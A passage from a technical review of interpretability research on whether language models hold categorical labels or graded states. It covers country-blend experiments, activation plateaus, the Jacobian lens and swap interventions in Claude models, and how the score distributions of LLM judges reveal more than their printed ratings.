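| 0.55 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.65 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The averages are identical, even though the switching network is never in a state between the two countries and the gradual one almost always is. *Verbalizable Representations* avoids this problem in its main plot by aligning each trial at its own threshold before combining them.

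The researchers also looked at single trials. For each pair of countries, they chose the α at which the average response was most ambiguous and plotted the shares for all trials at that α. In early layers the shares clustered around 0.5, as in a gradual network. In later layers they clustered near 0 and near 1, with few in between.

The shift to two clusters took longer than the figure of 38 per cent suggests. One part of the activation makes the model more likely to say one of the two names, according to a method called the Jacobian lens. Halfway through the model, that part was already clearly bimodal, but the rest still had many trials near 0.5 and became bimodal only later.

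Two clusters can appear even if each trial switches over a small range of α rather than at a single point. If each trial changed over a range of 0.05 in α while the thresholds were spread over 0.4, most trials would be near 0 or 1 at any given α. The two clusters show that the transitions are narrow compared with the spread of thresholds, but finding out how abrupt they are requires measuring the width of each trial's transition.

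Using countries also limits the conclusion. Countries are discrete, so it makes sense for a network to settle on one. With a continuous quantity, the same network might pass a blend of 25 and 34 degrees through to the end without settling on either.

### Stable regions

Other researchers had found similar jumps in smaller models. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, noticed that slightly changing a real activation has little effect on GPT-2's output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, then moved activations just after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's. They measured how far the resulting final-layer state, before the softmax, was from the original prompt's.

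When the prompts were dissimilar, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the distance hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle and then levelled off. When they were similar, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance rose almost in a straight line. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream contains large stable regions. Dissimilar prompts lie in different regions, and similar ones probably share a region.

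This combination would be expected if graded and categorical behaviour coexist. The jump separates regions, while differences within a region still affect the final state in proportion to their size. But the plots divide each distance by its value at the end of the path, so they show the shape of the change but not its size, and the total effect of moving from "mist" to "dust" could be very small.

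In a larger test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines, so the architecture alone does not produce the regions. The median curves could get steeper merely because the jumps of different pairs moved closer together, which is the averaging problem again, so Janiak and colleagues also measured the maximum slope for each pair separately. It rose too. The models had at most 7 billion parameters. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

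In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the jumps in GPT-2 Large to the feed-forward blocks. The plateaus disappeared when they held the output of those blocks constant along the path, while holding the attention output constant made little difference. Every layer sharpened the jump somewhat, so its sharpness depended mainly on the number of layers between where they blended the activations and where they measured the result.

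A toy calculation shows how small contributions add up. Suppose each layer replaces A's share of the blend, s, with 3s² − 2s³, a gentle S-shaped curve that leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged. A share of 0.4 becomes 0.35 after one layer, then 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03. After six layers it is 0.002, so the blend is almost entirely B even though no layer contains a threshold.

*Verbalizable Representations* treats 38 per cent of the depth as a meaningful boundary because several other measurements of the model change at about the same place. But if sharpening simply accumulates from layer to layer, the switch for the mixed countries would appear a certain number of layers after the blend, wherever the blend was made. Blending the activations at 20 per cent of the depth instead of at the input would test this. If the switch stayed at 38 per cent, that would support a special stage in the model, but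 if it moved later, that would point to accumulation.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped regions of activation space by moving activations around circles, keeping their length constant, and measuring how fast later activations changed. Real activations sat in basins where later activations changed slowly, separated by barriers where they changed quickly. English, Chinese and Greek text occupied separate basins in Llama 3.1 8B, and moving an activation from the English basin to the Chinese one switched the next token from English to Chinese.

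Finlayson and colleagues used this to choose a separate dose for each token that moved the activation to the bottom of the Chinese basin. On web text, 6.6 per cent of the predicted tokens were still clearly not Chinese, compared with 8.2 per cent for the best fixed dose and 18.7 per cent for the untuned one. The improvement over the best fixed dose is modest, but it suggests that the basins matter for behaviour. It is less clear whether anything graded remains inside a basin. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those of one word in slightly different contexts, which may lie along their own curve or surface.

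### Activations that no text produces

All three tests can create activations outside the network's normal range. For example, no text produces an embedding halfway between two countries, and no temperature is both 34 degrees and cold. The network's response to such a state may be weak evidence of how it handles a real borderline case.

Networks react differently to artificial activations than to real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built activations from sparse autoencoder features and found that they lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. Finlayson and colleagues generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Many layers shortened these random activations, whereas real activations usually grow. In the best layer of each of three models, growth distinguished real activations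 from random ones with a score of at least 0.965, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After more layers, the random activations began to grow at nearly the normal rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as the network moving them towards more natural states.

The switch between countries may therefore be a correction. The network receives an impossible embedding, and later layers pull it towards the nearest familiar embedding, which is one country or the other. This is hard to distinguish from a categorical switch when the inputs are countries, but the two explanations can be told apart with temperatures. If later layers turned a blend of 19 and 25 degrees into something close to 22, they would be correcting the activation while preserving its intermediate value.

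Straight-line blending adds a smaller distortion. The midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 0.71 times as long as either vector. After normalisation, the blend's direction changes twice as fast in the middle of the path as at the ends. Shinkle and Heimersheim avoided this by blending directions and lengths separately, and still found the jumps. They also found nearly identical curves in a version of GPT-2 Large without the usual normalisation. In the experiment with countries, early layers changed roughly in proportion to the blend, so this distortion cannot explain the later switch.

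Interchange interventions are safer in one respect, because both parts of the new activation come from real runs. The network may still be unable to produce the combination on its own, especially when the investigator pairs a degree with a conflicting category. Checking the new activation's length and its distance from real activations can reveal large problems, although Finlayson's random activations would pass many such checks.

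An investigator can also use the projection share without artificial activations, by running the same sentence with every temperature from 19 to 25 degrees. The runs at 19 and 25 serve as the endpoints, and the investigator computes the share of each temperature in between at every layer. If the shares rise evenly with temperature throughout the network while a blend of the embeddings for 19 and 25 switches abruptly, the abrupt switch is a reaction to the artificial input. If the real temperatures also cluster near the two endpoints in later layers, but those in a series that stays on one side of 22 degrees do not, the network is treating the 22-degree boundary as special.

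## When a network has a state that serves as the label

A label state is an internal state that the members of a category share and that later computation uses to identify the category without needing the details of the particular input. A network could treat the boundary at 22 degrees as special and still lack a label state for "hot". Its activations for 23 and 34 degrees might lie close together and far from those for 21, but later layers might never use these clusters as categories.

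### Conditions for a label state

An investigator can test five conditions:

- The members of the category share the state. Texts about days of 23 and 34 degrees should both produce it, whatever their wording.
- The state changes little with degree. It should be nearly the same at 23 degrees as at 34.
- Replacing the state changes what later computation treats the input as. If the investigator puts the "cold" state into a run at 34 degrees, the network should go on as if the day were cold.
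- Several different computations can read the state. The same replacement should change both the advice on clothing and the guess at the season.
- The state is distinct from the output it helps produce. It should occur before the answer, and also when the answer is a different word, such as "sandals".

A label can still vary in strength, for example with the network's confidence. But if its strength rises steadily as the input goes from 23 to 34 degrees, and later layers use that strength, it is a graded code even if it is named after a category.

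How many of these conditions matter depends on the account of representation. Baker and colleagues sort these accounts into three levels. On the most permissive, any internal state that statistically depends on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The gentle thermometer unit then represents "hot", because its activation carries information about whether the day is hot. Accounts at the second level require information that is useful for the system's goals, or a format that later computation could act on. The gentle unit qualifies here too, since a linear probe can read "hot" from it. Accounts at the third level require the system to actually use the state, and only these make the replacement condition necessary, because use requires a causal effect downstream.

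A state can carry information, be usable and be used, and still not be a label. It might vary with the degree of the property it represents, be used by only one part of the network, or be the network's output. The conditions that exclude these cases come from the idea of a label, not from the idea of representation.

Replacement also helps to identify errors. If a network treats a 15-degree day as hot, we want to say that it has mislabelled the day, but correlation alone gives no basis for that. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person whose glasses flip the image. Their visual system carries as much information as before, but they reach to the wrong side. If later layers treat a state as "hot" whenever it occurs, we can call it a mistake when the state occurs at 15 degrees.

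Whether a label needs several readers is more debatable. If a state's only effect is to turn on a fan, "hot" and "turn on the fan" describe it equally well. If the state also changes clothing advice and the choice between "summer" and "winter", "hot" is the better description. A state with one reader might be a label, but it would be hard to show that it labels the input rather than specifies an action.

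### Four simple systems

| System | Shared by members | Changes little with degree | Replacement changes the category | Several readers | Distinct from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's output unit | Roughly | Only far from the boundary | Only for readers outside the network | Only outside the network | No |
| Gentle thermometer unit with a threshold | No | No | Yes, but it changes the temperature too | Possible | Yes |
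| Network with two attractors | Yes, once settled | Yes, once settled | Yes, if later computation reads it | Possible | Yes |
| Learned codebook | Yes, within one entry | Yes, within one entry | Yes, if later computation reads it | Possible | Yes |

Nothing inside a classifier uses the value of its output unit, but a mail program may use it to move messages to a spam folder. Whether the output serves as a label therefore depends on whether the system includes that program. In a language model, each word produced becomes part of the input. Once the model has produced "hot", later positions can attend to the word and use it in many computations. The word is then a label with no trace of the degree of heat, even if the model had no label state before producing it.

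The gentle thermometer unit feeds into a threshold, but there is no label before the threshold. If we copy the unit's activation from a run at 34 degrees into a run at 21, the printed word changes from "cold" to "hot", and a fan controlled by the same activation speeds up to its setting for 34 degrees. If we checked only the word, we might think we had replaced a label. Every value of the activation corresponds to a particular temperature, so no edit to this unit can change the category without also changing the temperature it represents.

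Feedback can turn a graded state into a shared one. Take a unit that starts at x = (T − 22)/20 and then repeatedly updates itself:

x(next) = tanh(2x)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

| Temperature | Start | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.63 | −0.96 |
| 23 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
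| 34 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The values −0.96 and 0.96 are attractors, stable states towards which nearby states move. After two steps, the unit's activations for 23 and 25 degrees are clearly different, but after eight, those for 23 and 34 differ by less than 0.001. If a small disturbance moves the settled unit from 0.96 to 0.5, it returns to 0.96, so the state can survive noise and outlast the input. Whether the state is a label for "hot" depends on what uses the unit's output.

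Some networks with feedback have a continuous line or ring of stable states, so they can hold a graded value, such as a temperature, instead of a category. Categories can also form without feedback. A transformer has no feedback within a single pass, but its successive layers can turn a blend of categories into a clearer choice of one, much as feedback can.

A learned codebook makes the jump exact. The network learns a list of vectors e(1), e(2) and so on, finds the one closest to its activation h, and passes on only that vector:

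h(new) = e(k), where k minimises |h − e(k)|²

Suppose that h is the temperature and the codebook entries are 10, 18, 26 and 34. Temperatures of 23 and 29 both become 26, and 31 and 40 both become 34. Later layers cannot recover the difference between 23 and 29 unless another connection carries h past the codebook. But "hot" has two entries, so each entry labels a narrower range, and the network has a state for "hot" only if something later treats the two alike. Several codebooks together can also record degree. Four codebooks of 16 entries each have 65,536 combinations, enough to record a temperature in very small steps.

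### The Jacobian lens

Language models have no built-in attractors or codebook, so an investigator first has to find states that might be labels. Researchers at Anthropic introduced a method for this, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens finds the words that an activation disposes the model to say, now or later.

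Imagine changing the activation at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny amount. This changes the final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change, and the researchers averaged it over many texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

Here norm is the model's normalisation, and W is the matrix that turns its final vector into logits. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the researchers read as a ranked list. Replacing J(ℓ) with the identity matrix gives an older method, the logit lens, which assumes that every layer uses the same directions as the final layer.

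Averaging over many contexts separates a direction's general effect from its effect on a particular prompt. Suppose a direction for spiders raises the logit of "spider" by 0.5 in every context, and the logit of "eight" by 2 only in the one context out of a hundred that asks about legs. "Eight" would rank first on the prompt about legs, but its average increase would be only 0.02, compared with 0.5 for "spider". The study used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each.

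Each word has a J-lens vector, its row in the matrix W·J(ℓ). There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so enough of them could be combined to produce nearly any activation. Sums are therefore limited to a few vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. The J-space is the set of activations that such sums can produce. Any activation can then be split into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. Readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network and become predictions of the next token in the last few layers, so the layers in between are the useful ones for finding labels.

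To test whether a word's vector does anything, the researchers swap it with another:

h(new) = h + V(c(swapped) − c), with c = V⁺h

The columns of V are the two vectors. The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives c, the amounts of the two vectors that best fit the activation h. If the vectors were perpendicular and had length one, and h contained 3 of "Spanish" and 0.2 of "French", the new activation would contain 0.2 of "Spanish" and 3 of "French", with everything else unchanged. If h contains almost nothing of either, the swap has almost no effect.

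### A character count with and without a number

Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text as a position along a curve in its activations. To see whether a model also represents such a count as a number word, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages with wrapped lines and asked it to continue the passage, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of the word for that number.

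In one example, the model wrapped its continuation at about the right column, although no number was among the lens's top three words anywhere in the prompt. When the question asked for the count, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered 46. When the question asked for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at still more positions and the model answered "F", for "forty". The researchers then swapped every number in the forties with its counterpart in the sixties. The stated count became 65 and the letter became "S", but the line break did not move. Results for eleven passages followed the same pattern.

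The unchanged line break is weak evidence, because the swap had almost no number content to exchange. But the model wrapped the text correctly even though no number appeared in the lens, so it must have had some information about line length, presumably in a form like the curve in Haiku.

The count of 65 is also slightly off, since the counterpart of 46 is 66. The lens often contains several neighbouring numbers, which may explain the error. In another experiment, "forty" appeared after a line of 40 characters, along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". These number words may overlap like the features that tile a scale, in which case their combined pattern could itself be a graded code. The first-letter task cannot detect such a code because every number in the sixties starts with S. One could test for a graded code directly by lengthening a line one character at a time and tracking the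 strength of each number word.

### A language name that only some tasks use

In the counting experiment, the label appeared only when the task required it. The second experiment used a label present in every task. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was evident but never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" and "French" at the positions of the question.

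| Task | "Spanish" in the lens | Result of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | Yes | Still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Still notices an inserted French sentence |
| Name the language | Yes | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | Gabriel García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |

The language name appeared about equally often in all four tasks. In the two tasks whose answers named or used the language, the answers followed the swap on nearly every trial. The swap had little effect on the other two tasks. This null result is more informative than the unchanged line break, because here the language name was present and could be swapped. If the model had detected the inserted sentence by comparing language names, the swap should have made the French sentence seem to match the rest.

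The swap did not change the passage, so the model could still have inferred the language from it. It could have done the same when naming the language, yet it answered "French". The contrast between tasks is convincing, but it shows only that continuing the text does not depend on the edited label. Every Spanish word in the passage is a clue to the language, and the model may have other internal states that serve as a label when it continues the text.

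A label can therefore be absent, present but unused, or present and used, depending on the task. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares continuing the passage to speaking grammatically without thinking about grammar. The comparison is helpful, but nobody can yet predict whether the model will need the label for an arbitrary task, which the paper lists among its open questions.

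Two other experiments distinguish a property from its name. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it produced one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When it was asked to name the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the same passage.

The researchers also asked the model to imagine, for example, that a piece of JavaScript was Python. This raised "python" in the lens by several standard deviations, but the output of a linear probe for real Python code, with the probe's J-space part removed, moved by at most about one standard deviation. The reverse happened for some properties. Past-tense sentences moved a tense probe's output by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

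The second result is better evidence that a model can encode a category without the category's name, because the word "past" appears neither in a past-tense sentence nor in the lens. An instruction to imagine Python contains the word "Python", and in similar tests, merely mentioning a concept often made it appear in the lens.

### One edit and several answers

If several computations use the same label, changing that label should change all their answers to match. The researchers made the same swap between "France" and "China" whichever question Sonnet 4.5 was answering, and the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent.

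The fact that one edit changed several answers does not establish that they all depend on one shared representation. Anthropic concludes that they do, because if each question had its own copy, the edit could have changed at most one answer. But a J-lens vector is an average over many contexts, so it could be a blend of several directions, each used by a different part of the network, and swapping it would change all the copies at once. Looking for parts of the "France" vector that change the capital but not the language would help decide whether the representation is shared.

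The full test used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each group. The swap made the appropriate answer the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, 34 of 96 with months and animals combined, and none of 48 with number words. Swaps mostly failed where the original word was already weak in the lens. The evidence for a shared label is therefore good for countries and much weaker for the other groups.

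Some of the same experiments show that a label can be distinct from the output. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers without printing "spider", but the word appears in the lens partway through the network. Swapping it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new word in 70 per cent of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

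Swapping the animal vectors took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up its number of legs. If the "spider" vector worked only because it contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same layers.

The same word's vector can be a label in one layer and part of the output in another. In one experiment, a prompt described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" vector from late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it from earlier middle layers hardly affected naming the country, but made the model say "France" about five times as often when asked for a different one. Avoiding the implied country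 seems to depend on a state that represents it without being a plan to say its name. Someone who edits only late layers could easily mistake a planned word for a label.

### Is the lens circular?

A fair objection to some of the results is that the J-lens finds directions that affect the model's words, so it is unsurprising that editing them changes its words. In one test, the researchers recorded the activation before the reply to a prompt such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. Only 6 to 7 per cent of the resulting vector's variance lay in the J-space. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and swapped its choice for another item.

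| What they swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The lens selects for saying a word, so a large gap was likely. The researchers also rescaled every change to the same size, which enlarges the J-space part almost four times relative to the remainder. The figures therefore compare the effects of changes of the same size, not what each part contributes in an ordinary run.

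The hidden-step questions provide a better test, because the answer is not the word whose vector the researchers edit. For 90 such questions, they built a vector for the hidden concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. The part of this vector in the J-space held about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping that part changed the answer appropriately in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. When the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder worked in only 6 per cent of trials, so most of its effect evidently came from later layers writing the new concept back into the J-space.

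These results answer the circularity objection for this kind of reasoning, because the lens was built to find words the model might say, and that did not guarantee that a further step would use the same directions as input. The lens can still find only labels the model is disposed to put into words. An attractor that stands for "this line is nearly full" could meet all five conditions and never appear in the lens, so the absence of a word there is evidence only against a verbal label.

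One experiment leaves open whether the model can classify without a label. Researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers. In the heaviest version, accuracy on hidden-step questions fell to near zero, while the model still classified the sentiment of texts about as well as before. But the researchers kept the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens, so as not to block the answer itself. The vectors for "positive" and "negative" may therefore have survived where the model needed them.

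### Missing words and misleading ones

The vocabulary limits what the lens can show. A concept such as "photosynthesis" takes several tokens and has no J-lens vector, so the lens can show at most its first token. The researchers partly solved this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that the word would naturally complete. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages, subtracted the overall mean and corrected for the directions in which activations generally vary most.

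Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of Swan Lake from Russian to German. Across 112 swaps, the template lens worked about equally well for short and long names, while the J-lens got much worse as names got longer. However, because the template lens learns from contexts where the model is about to output the word, it sometimes picks up the final answer in early layers, before the intermediate step. This makes it less suited to separating a label from the output.

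Number words are a different problem, because many of them are single tokens. *Verbalizable Representations* offers two explanations for the 48 failures. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of a number may not line up with the vector for the number's name. Other studies of numbers make the second explanation plausible. GPT-J, for example, represents numbers with a straight direction and several circles, and swapping along two fixed directions would not reproduce a move around those circles. Yet the swap from the forties to the sixties did work when the model had to report a count. Number vectors can evidently have effects where they are strong in the lens, so the failures do not prove that numbers lack labels.

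The lens also contains words that are not labels for the input. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list, the words "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" appeared. A word's appearance in the lens therefore doesn't establish that the model has classified the input that way. To test this, an investigator needs to swap the candidate word and check whether the model's later answers about the input change.

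### Does a label switch on or fade in?

None of the language or counting experiments varied how clearly an input belonged to its category, so they do not test whether the label stays nearly the same when that clarity changes. The main evidence comes from the experiment with blended country names, where the response along the two names' vectors became all-or-none by the middle of the network.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss this question at length. The two neuroscientists work on a theory in which information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many brain processes can read. They accept the counting and language results, and describe the count as passing from an automatic to an accessible form when the task requires it. Their main reservation is that the paper does not fully demonstrate all-or-none entry into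 the workspace. In their theory, the contents of the workspace can vary in intensity, but any given item should be either present or absent.

Dehaene and Naccache propose showing a multimodal model an image at many levels of contrast. If the theory applies, early layers should respond more strongly as contrast rises, while the J-space should switch on at some threshold. After their first draft, the Anthropic team added the experiment with blended countries, which Dehaene and Naccache take as a sign of such a switch. The images would still be a better test because faint images are natural inputs, unlike blended embeddings.

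Dehaene and Naccache also point to the "spiky" scores in the lens, where a few words score far above the rest. They expect this pattern from a continuous system that emulates discrete symbols. Researchers measure spikiness by excess kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme. A high value shows that few words are active at once, but not whether each word's score can take intermediate values. If 990 of 1,000 words score 0 and the other ten all score 10, the excess kurtosis is about 95. If those ten instead score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, it is about 166.

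Their commentary is expert scrutiny but isn't independent, because Anthropic invited it and it grew out of several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the research.

### Evidence from open models

Nearly all of these results come from Claude models, whose weights only Anthropic can examine. Other researchers can apply the method to open models, because Anthropic released the code and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia has fitted lenses for dozens of them.

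*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes one such attempt with Google's Gemma-3-4b-pt, a small 34-layer model. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". A lens fitted on 616 Wikipedia passages showed "spiders" at layer 21 and as the top word at layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. The logit lens did not show "spider" until after layer 26.

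The Gemma result supports the claim that the lens can find an unspoken intermediate concept in a model that Anthropic did not build. But the test used a single prompt and no swaps, so it does not show that Gemma's later layers use the state as a label. The causal results for Claude would be more convincing if other teams repeated the language and country swaps on several open models.

Researchers can also use open models to test a graded category from start to finish. They could give a model the same weather report with every temperature from 10 to 34 degrees and measure the strength of "hot" and "cold" in the middle layers. If "hot" rises steadily with temperature, it is probably a name for part of a scale. If it switches on near some boundary and then stays level, it behaves like a label. They could then replace "hot" with "cold" in those layers while the model processes the 34-degree report,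 and ask it what to wear and what the thermometer reads. If the model recommends a coat but still gives 34 degrees, it has a label that it can use separately from the temperature.

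## What categorical answers reveal about graded states

A language model's answer, whether a word, a grade, or a yes or no, usually shows little about the graded state behind it. Researchers can often learn more from the probabilities of the answers the model did not give, from repeated runs, or from the activations. Models also answer questions about their own internal states, and those answers are harder to check.

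### One grade, two distributions

Companies and researchers often use a language model as a judge that grades other models' answers. Suppose a judge rates two essays from 1 to 5, and its next-token probabilities are as follows:

| Rating | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Most probable rating | 3 | 3 |
| Mean rating | 3.85 | 2.90 |

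The mean weights each rating r by its probability:

mean = Σ r · p(r)

The probability-weighted average rating for essay A is 3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.25 = 3.85. The judge prints 3 for both essays, although it gives essay A a 60 per cent chance of a higher rating and essay B no chance. If the provider hides the probabilities, an investigator can sample the rating many times and average the results. Essay A's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.79, so the average of ten samples is typically off by about 0.25, which is accurate enough to distinguish the two essays in most cases.

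A yes-or-no question loses even more, since a judge prints the same "yes" at a probability of 0.55 as at 0.95.

A mean score of 3 can come from a judge that is certain of 3 or from one that is split evenly between 1 and 5. The first judge may be scoring an average essay, and the second an essay that readers either love or hate. Like the soft outputs of an image classifier, a mean of 3.85 describes the model's output and does not show that any activation varies with quality.

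### How much the mean recovers

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judge models on pairs of responses where people had preferred one. A judge received one point for favouring the preferred response and half a point for a tie. Taking the mean of a judge's probability distribution over answers was more accurate than taking its most probable answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. Using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent when it scored each response separately from 1 to 9 without writing an explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent.

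Nearly all of this gain came from ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17 per cent of the pairs and Llama's on 35 per cent. Among those ties, the means picked the right response 72 and 69 per cent of the time, whereas a tie counts as 50 per cent. Breaking ties therefore accounts for about 3.7 points of GPT-4o's 4.0-point gain and 6.7 points of Llama's 7.1-point gain. The mean mostly supplied a preference that rounding had hidden, and it rarely corrected a wrong choice. A finer scale did not reliably reduce ties. With 99 grades instead of 9, Llama's fell to 24 per cent of pairs, but GPT-4o's rose to 20 per cent.

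Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found similar crowding in 12 judge models. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored the better response higher in 50.1 per cent of pairs and tied in 42.5 per cent. Some judges gave even the worse responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. Girrbach and colleagues compared the printed rating with three alternatives: the mean, the probability of "yes" when the judge was asked whether the response was good, and a linear probe trained on pairs of better and worse responses. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method ordered correctly, averaged over ten benchmarks, with ties in the printed ratings broken at random.

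| Judge | Printed rating, 1 to 10 | Mean | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74 | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 80 | 75 | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78 | 82 | 74 | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |

Girrbach and colleagues write that the mean and the probability of "yes" consistently match or exceed the printed rating, but three entries in this table contradict that. The largest exception is Qwen's mean, which they attribute to poorly calibrated logits. The answer format could also explain it, because Qwen splits 10 into the tokens "1" and "0", and a calculation that uses only the next token could count a 10 as a 1. Llama 3 has a single token for 10 and would not have this problem. Whatever the cause, the probe and the probability of "yes" did well on Qwen, so the information seems to have been present in the model.

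Ordering two responses is also easier than measuring how far apart they are. Selene's means had an average correlation of 0.64 with ratings by people or GPT-4, compared with only 0.52 for its probabilities of "yes". Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so responses of quite different quality had similar values. Converting the probabilities to log odds would spread them out without changing their order.

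Later work supports using the whole distribution but gives no general method. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that scores based on the distribution usually beat the single chosen score, but the effect of the scale's range varied across judges and datasets. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) compared probes with models' own answers about how relevant a document is to a search query, and found that which one agreed better with human labels depended on the model.

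### One judgement behind two formats

A model can also seem to contradict itself when the answer format changes. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Both answers underrate the similarity, but they could come from the same internal state if the model represents the similarity as 3 and answers "Yes" only above 3.5.

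Feldhus and colleagues propose that a group of components in the middle and late layers computes a graded judgement, whatever the answer format, and that later components turn it into a rating or a verdict. To test this, they recorded the shared components' activations on a prompt that deserved a top rating, then inserted them into a classification run that would normally end in a negative answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, four of the five tasks had enough data to judge, and on three of those four, at least 99 per cent of the answers became positive. Across all five models, however, fewer than half of the answers changed in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and task.

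They attribute the failures mainly to the later components, which may not accept a pattern from a different format. They also acknowledge that the shared components may represent the judgement differently in each format, in which case the model would not have one judgement behind both answers. The case for a shared judgement is good for Qwen2.5-7B but much weaker for the other models. Even the successful swaps do not demonstrate a graded code, because they change both the degree and the category.

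Adjusting one direction in small steps gives more relevant evidence. In Gemma-3-12B, this moved the rating of one sentence pair from 3 to 4 with a smooth crossover. Feldhus and colleagues also used such a direction as a score, without training on human labels. On a small set of preference data, the direction score did better than the printed rating in four of the five models. On restaurant and shop reviews with one to five stars, the mean of the rating probabilities did better than the direction score.

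### Stated confidence and internal uncertainty

A statement of confidence is a categorical answer. If a model assigns "80 per cent" a probability of 0.55 and "90 per cent" a probability of 0.45, it prints 80, although the mean is 84.5. But that mean only summarises the model's likely statements about its confidence, which may have little to do with how uncertain it was when it produced its answer. Other signs of uncertainty include the probability of the answer itself, the share of repeated runs that reach the same answer, and the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether its answer is correct.

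Researchers usually check a model's stated confidence against its accuracy. Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Calibration alone does not show that a model tracks its uncertainty from one question to the next. A model that is right on 90 per cent of questions and always claims to be 90 per cent sure is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence does not help anyone find the wrong answers.

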